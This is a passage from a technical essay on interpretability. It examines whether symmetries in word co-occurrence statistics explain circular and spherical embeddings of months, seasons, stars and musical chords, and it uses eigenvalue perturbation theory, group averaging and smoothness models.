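| *Astronomy for Young Australians* (1866) | 0.26 |
| *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888) | 0.22 |

The four texts contain 131,000 words in total and mention 39 objects often enough to count. Embeddings built from these texts had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled.

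The selection makes this second result partly circular. The cosines of the angles between objects are the inner products of their positions on the sphere, and a degree-1 embedding reproduces this table of inner products, so books chosen for a high correlation with the table are likely to produce a recognisable sphere. The shuffled comparison doesn't correct for this, because it starts from the four books already chosen.

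Chance alone is unlikely to explain the selection of these four books. About one book in 24 would pass a 5% test by accident, and all four would have passed at about the 1% level. Some observing guides do seem to mention neighbouring objects together, but the selection can't support a claim about astronomy writing in general. The five best candidates among the other books scored between −0.08 and 0.14, so the contrast with Wikipedia is between the best four of 24 books and a single corpus that nobody selected.

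Storan and colleagues argue that their measure identifies a genre, the guided tour of the sky. One of the rejected books, *Astronomy for Young Folks* (1922), complicates this claim. Its successive objects are typically 26 degrees apart, closer than in any of the four chosen guides, yet its correlation is −0.08. They explain that the book keeps returning to the same famous objects. But this result also means that a text can describe neighbouring objects in succession without having the symmetry.

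The degree-2 harmonics are a fairer test, since the selection didn't directly favour them. Their average cosine in the books was 0.39, compared with 0.27 when the objects were shuffled. The evidence is positive but modest, since 95% of shuffles scored below 0.35. A better test would choose the books using half the objects and measure the harmonics with the other half.

### Whether the books are simply too short

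The sphere in the books is much rougher than the one in Mistral, and Storan and colleagues argue that the small corpus is enough to explain the difference. They treated the kernel fitted to the four books as exact and generated random counts from it 1,000 times. At the books' length, 90% of the simulated cosines fell between 0.27 and 0.56. The books' real cosine of 0.55 is therefore as high as a perfectly symmetric source of this size would usually give. With 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly four to eight million words, the simulations matched Mistral's 0.92.

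The simulation shows that the roughness is not evidence against the symmetry, but it doesn't provide much evidence for the symmetry, because such a wide range of scores would also be compatible with a kernel that varied across the sky. The estimate of four to eight million words is probably too low, because choosing the books with the highest correlations tends to exaggerate how strongly association depends on angle, and a weaker dependence would need more text to show up as clearly.

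A large model could easily have read that much stargazing prose, but it has also read far more text like Wikipedia, where the star names show no relation to the sky. If training pooled all the counts, those from observing guides would be negligible. The explanation works only if the model uses context to separate the astronomical uses from the rest, as Gemma did with May. The sphere is weak in sentences that aren't about the night sky, which fits this account.

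The model could also have learned the positions from catalogues. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the reasoning models for coordinates, the models placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere does. A model that knows the positions might arrange the names on a sphere whenever a sentence is about what is nearby, even if the names never appeared near each other in text. However, gpt-oss-120b gave the coordinates about as accurately as the others but hardly formed a sphere, so knowing the positions isn't enough to produce one.

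## How much departure from symmetry the explanation can bear

The statistics of real corpora are only roughly symmetric. To decide whether a rough symmetry can still explain an embedding, we need to know how far the statistics depart from exact symmetry and how much that departure changes the embedding's shape.

### Averaging over the group

The R² scores of Storan and colleagues start from the averaged table,

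A(x, y) = (1/|G|) · Σ M*(g·x, g·y),

where the sum runs over all |G| elements g. Of all tables with the exact symmetry, A is the closest to M* in total squared error. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ (M* − A)² / Σ (M* − m)²,

where m is the mean entry and both sums run over all pairs of words.

Weak symmetries get a high R² automatically because they leave many values free. If the entries were random numbers, R² would average roughly (free values − 1)/(independent entries − 1). Transposition and inversion of the triads leave 19 free values out of 300, so the average would be about 0.06. For an action that left 200 free values, it would be about 0.67.

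The diagonal entries of a real table, which pair each word with itself, also usually differ from the rest. Every transitive action groups these entries together, which raises R² whether or not the rest of the hypothesis is right. Shuffling the labels gives a fair baseline because every shuffled table keeps the same entries on its diagonal.

A held-out test can show whether the departures from symmetry are noise, which a relabelling test can't. We average the table from one part of the corpus and use it to predict another part. An averaged table with too many free values will fit noise in the first part, while one with too few will miss differences that both parts share.

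### Rival symmetries for Bach's chords

Storan and colleagues compared eight hypotheses about the triads in Bach's chorales.

| Hypothesis | Free values | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No symmetry | 300 | 1 |
| Transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| The PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
| Separate transposition of major and minor triads | 15 | 0.440 |
| A single cycle that alternates major and minor triads | 13 | 0.699 |
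| Transposition and inversion, with only two values for major–minor pairs | 9 | 0.435 |
| Transposition, with each major triad merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |

The PLR group comes from music theory. Its three basic moves take C major to C minor (P), E minor (L) and A minor (R). As an abstract group it is the same as the group of transpositions and inversions, and its action on the triads is also free and transitive, but it moves the chords differently. Doing L and then R takes C major to G major and A minor to D minor. Under this symmetry, C major would have to appear with A minor as often as G major does with D minor, even though the first pair shares two notes and the second only one. The low score shows that the fit depends on how the group acts on the chords, not just on which abstract group it is.

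Separate transposition can move the major triads while the minor ones stay fixed, so it requires every major–minor pair to have the same association. Ordinary transposition allows twelve values for these pairs instead of one, which raises R² from 0.440 to 0.830. Much of the regularity in the chorales therefore lies in which minor triads accompany which major ones.

The unaveraged table predicted held-out chorales slightly better than the symmetric ones when the tables were estimated from half the collection. With only twelve chorales, transposition and inversion did best of the eight hypotheses. An approximate symmetry should behave this way, because averaging removes real asymmetry along with noise. When data are scarce, most of what it removes is noise, but the noise shrinks as data are added and the asymmetry does not.

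### Eigenvalues and gaps

R² weights every entry equally, but the visible shape of an embedding depends on a few leading eigenvectors. Suppose M* = S + E, where S is a table that has the group's symmetry and E is the error. The relevant measure of E's size is its operator norm ‖E‖, the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, which for tables like these equals E's largest absolute eigenvalue.

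By Weyl's inequality, adding E to S moves no eigenvalue by more than ‖E‖, so two eigenvalues that are equal in S differ by at most 2‖E‖ afterward. The two leading eigenvalues for the months in text8 differ by 0.58, so ‖E‖ must be at least 0.29 in that case.

Eigenvectors are more delicate. Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 that they stay close to the originals when the error is small compared with the gap between eigenvalues. Their condition mixes eigenvalues from before and after the change. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a bound that needs only the original gap. For the d leading eigenvectors, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the compact form

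sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1}),

where Θ is the largest angle between the space they span before the change and the space they span after it.

*Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem is about the spaces eigenvectors span because single eigenvectors are a problem when eigenvalues repeat. When two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, a tiny error can turn them by a large angle, but the plane they span is stable as long as the other eigenvalues are far enough away.

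The four seasons from the first section, with kernel values of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, illustrate this. Suppose writers mention winter and spring together more often, which raises that one entry from 0.4 to 0.5. After we subtract the average vector, the eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The first eigenvector is now (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts winter and spring with summer and autumn. Before the change, any direction in the leading plane was an equally valid first eigenvector, including the contrast between winter and summer, (1, 0, −1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Even a tiny increase in the winter–spring entry would have selected the new direction. But the plane itself tilts by only 4.7 degrees. Winter and spring move to (0.49, ±0.42), and summer and autumn to (−0.49, ∓0.50), so the square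 becomes slightly narrower on the winter–spring side.

Here ‖E‖ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.6, so the theorem allows a tilt of up to 19.5 degrees. This bound is conservative, but the size of the gap matters. If neighbouring seasons had started with an association of 0.125, the third eigenvalue would have been 0.85 and the gap 0.05. The same increase of 0.1 would then tilt the plane by 32 degrees, and the theorem would give no useful limit, because its bound on the sine would be 4 and a sine cannot exceed 1.

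In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they voted differently in 2005. Their model treats the two parties as identical copies, so exchanging the parties is a symmetry, and the second and third eigenvalues should be equal. The measured values were 0.00764 and 0.00634. The first eigenvalue, whose eigenvector separated the parties, was 0.13192. They attribute the difference between the second and third eigenvalues to noise and guess, from plots of the eigenvectors, that the corresponding two eigenvectors still span the plane the model predicts.

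The theorem also helps explain why harmonics can be clear even when R² is low. Yu and colleagues point out that in a large table ‖E‖ may be much smaller than the square root of the total squared error. If the errors in an n × n table are independent with typical size s, that square root is about ns, while ‖E‖ is about 2s√n. For 188 celestial objects, these are 188s and 27s. Half the variation in Mistral's similarities could therefore lie outside the rotational symmetry without hiding the sphere, provided that half has no strong pattern. Systematic errors obscure the symmetry more because they push many entries in the same direction, which is why the difference between stars and constellations dominated the first component.

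### Deleting every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested a much larger disturbance. They took M* for 25,000 words of Wikipedia and set every entry pairing two months, or a month with itself, to 0, the value for unrelated words. Then they computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table and plotted the months, leaving May out when they fitted the axes.

The months still formed a circle in calendar order. The inner products between their vectors even came close to the original associations that the researchers had deleted. (Their abstract describes the experiment as removing the sentences in which two months appear together, but they edited the table. Removing sentences would also have changed the counts for months with other words.)

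The result depends on limiting the embedding to 1,000 dimensions. If there were as many dimensions as words, word2vec's word and context vectors could reproduce the zeros exactly. A 1,000-dimensional embedding can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, and altering 144 of 625 million entries barely affects those. The seasonal pattern in the other words then fills in what is missing for the months.

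To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues built a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros between months. The circle reappeared, this time with May included. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in the wrong order. As they added more seasonal words, the error in the months' positions fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of words.

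Choosing seasonal words partly builds in the result. Karkada and colleagues scored each word by how closely its similarity to the twelve months followed one wave per year in calendar order, so the highest-scoring words already fit that pattern. But the full-vocabulary experiment involved no selection, and randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

### A hidden time of year

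Their explanation starts from the time of year t, a latent variable that makes each seasonal word more or less likely. If word i has its peak at tᵢ, then

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at 0, falls away symmetrically on both sides and averages zero over the year. Suppose also that, once the time of year is known, seeing one word tells us nothing more about another. Averaging over the year then gives

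P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(s) is the average of g(u)g(u + s) over the year. The association between two words depends only on the time between their peaks, so the model derives the translation symmetry from a cause.

If N such words have evenly spaced peaks, the eigenvalues and the gaps between different pairs grow in proportion to N. Deleting the entries for twelve months creates an error of fixed size, so by the Davis–Kahan theorem its effect on the leading eigenvectors shrinks towards zero as N grows.

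The effect is easy to calculate if g is a single weak wave, so that M* is roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle between two words on the circle of the year. Before the deletion, all N words lie on one circle. Afterwards the months are still evenly spaced, but they lie on a smaller circle inside it. With 12 other seasonal words evenly spread over the year, the months' circle has 62% of the radius of the other words' circle. This rises to 91% with 108 other words and 99% with 1,188.

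They stay even because the deletion doesn't break the months' symmetry. It leaves a block of zeros, which stays the same under any rearrangement of the months, including the twelve shifts. Because the experiment removes the information in that block, the order must come from links such as the one between "December" and "ski".

Those links don't have an exact symmetry under shifts. If December moved to January, "ski" would have to move to a word that differs only in having a season one month later, and English has no such word. The model avoids this problem by assigning the symmetry to the year itself and assuming that seasonal words are spread evenly across it.

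Words also carry information unrelated to season, so Karkada and colleagues extended the model to give each word a season and several binary attributes, such as singular or plural. If all these influences are independent, the seasonal waves and the attribute contrasts remain separate eigenvectors. Like the basic model of analogies, the extended model assumes that there is a word for every combination of season and attributes.

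### Maps that almost respect a group

Approximate symmetry can also arise in a map fitted to a model's activations. Suppose we fit a matrix F that takes each month's vector to the next. In a true representation of Z₁₂, applying F twelve times would leave every vector unchanged, but applying a fitted matrix twelve times will usually change the vectors slightly.

Gowers and Hatami (2015), in *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups*, consider functions f that assign a unitary matrix (one that preserves lengths) to each element of a finite group. They prove that if f(gh) is close to f(g)f(h) for every pair of elements g and h, then f is close to a true representation. Close means that the average squared error is small, scaled so that it doesn't grow with the dimension n of the matrices.

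The true representation may need slightly more or fewer dimensions than the approximate one. For example, take a group whose smallest non-trivial irreducible representation has a large dimension n + 1, and delete the last row and column of each matrix. The remaining n × n matrices still nearly follow the group's multiplication rule, but the group's only true n-dimensional representation sends every element to the identity, so it is very different from these matrices.

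An earlier theorem by Kazhdan measures error in the operator norm, which keeps the dimension fixed. If every product is accurate to within some ε below 1/200, a true representation lies within 2ε of the map. That threshold is strict for fitted maps. If F turned the first plane by 31 degrees a month, which is the median step in text8, twelve steps would overshoot a full turn by 12 degrees. That is an error of about 0.21, well above 1/200. In this simple case, changing the turn to 30 degrees still gives a nearby representation.

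These theorems are not about words. Sending every element of the group to the identity matrix is a perfect representation, but it maps every month to itself. We would still have to show that the fitted maps take each month to the right one, that the counts have the symmetry, and that the model applies such maps when it computes. The theorems also don't cover relations without inverses, such as "is a kind of".

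### Loops and waves without a group

Modell and colleagues explain curved embeddings without using a group. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year, and contrast this with theories that also give the feature a group structure. Their first hypothesis is that the model assigns each value a different direction, which changes continuously with the value. The directions must then form a closed loop if the values form a circle, and an open curve if the values form an interval.

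This claim is weak for a small set of separate words. Any assignment of vectors to twelve isolated points is continuous, so any twelve different directions for the months would satisfy it. The hypothesis is substantive only if the months are samples from a continuous year.

Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them. Lengths along the embedded curve are then proportional to lengths along the feature. The hypothesis is a local version of the assumption behind translation symmetry, so the two accounts are more similar than they first appear.

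The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 passed the first test, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between date and position along the curve. They failed the second when Modell and colleagues measured distance in years, because recent years were further apart along the curve. On the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. But some rescaling of the dates will make the spacing along any smooth curve even, so the good fit is informative only to the extent that there was a reason to choose this scale in advance.

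Diaconis and colleagues show how much structure can come from order alone. They first assumed that legislators sit at equal intervals on a line and that similarity falls exponentially with distance. The leading patterns were a sine wave with 0.58 cycles and a cosine wave with 1.02 cycles, which together trace a horseshoe. Karkada and colleagues later used the same kind of calculation for historical years.

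They also suggest a more general reason, a property called total positivity, which requires certain combinations of products in the table to be non-negative whenever the items are in order. For example, if a comes before b and c comes before d, the product of the a–c and b–d similarities must be at least the product of the a–d and b–c similarities. By standard theory, the first pattern then rises steadily from one end of the line to the other and the second rises and falls once, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

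A small example shows that equal spacing is unnecessary. Put four words in a row, with associations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 between neighbours. For words further apart, multiply the associations along the way, so the first and third get 0.4. No rearrangement except the identity preserves this table. After we subtract the average vector, the two leading coordinates are:

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
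| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.65 |
| 4 | −0.82 | −0.28 |

The first coordinate changes steadily along the row, and the second rises and then falls, so the four points form a lopsided horseshoe even without a group symmetry.

### Predictions that separate symmetry from smoothness

A loop in the right order is therefore weak evidence for a group. The two accounts differ in more exact predictions, here for the twelve months:

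| Property | Symmetry under the twelve shifts | Smooth dependence on the time of year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eigenvalues for each circle | equal | may differ |
| Distances from the centre in each plane | the same for every month | may vary |
| Coordinates | exact waves with whole numbers of cycles | smooth, but of no fixed form |

These properties can fail separately. If the association between words is the cosine of the angle between them on a circle, but the words are unevenly spaced, every word still lies at the same distance from the centre before we subtract the average. The two eigenvalues, however, are proportional to 1 + r and 1 − r, where r is the length of the average of the unit vectors drawn at twice each word's angle. Even spacing makes r zero. For the four colour words placed at their HSV angles, r is 0.25, which gives the eigenvalues 2.5 and 1.5. So when no shift of the words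 is a symmetry, the radii can still be equal, though the eigenvalues usually differ.

Noise complicates the eigenvalue test, because a finite sample from a perfectly symmetric source will almost never produce exactly equal eigenvalues. The test should compare the observed gap between eigenvalues with the gaps that such a source would produce by chance. Storan and colleagues simulated these chance gaps for the astronomy books. The same method could show whether the gap of 0.58 for the months is larger than sampling error would explain.

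In music, each account explains something the other doesn't. Symmetry explains why the major and minor triads form equal circles, but not why the planes in Bach's chorales came in the order k = 5, 2, 3. That order is easier to understand if we count in fifths instead of semitones. Moving up a fifth turns these planes by 30, 60 and 90 degrees, ignoring direction, so they are the waves with one, two and three cycles around the circle of fifths. We would expect the slowest waves to come first if the association between chords changes smoothly around that circle.

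Words in a taxonomy don't vary along a continuous variable, and continuity puts almost no restriction on a finite set of words, but symmetry under swapping branches still predicts specific contrasts. For historical years and the loop of hues, smoothness can explain the general shape even though no group shifts the words.

The months are the hardest case to decide, because an evenly spaced calendar with a smooth, uniform influence on text has the symmetry automatically. A test on held-out text could compare a model of the counts in which association depends only on the interval between months with one in which it can also change gradually through the year. If the second model predicted new text no better than the first, the twelve shifts would describe the counts well. If it predicted better, the months would form a smooth loop with only an approximate symmetry, and the size of the improvement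 would measure how far the symmetry is from exact.
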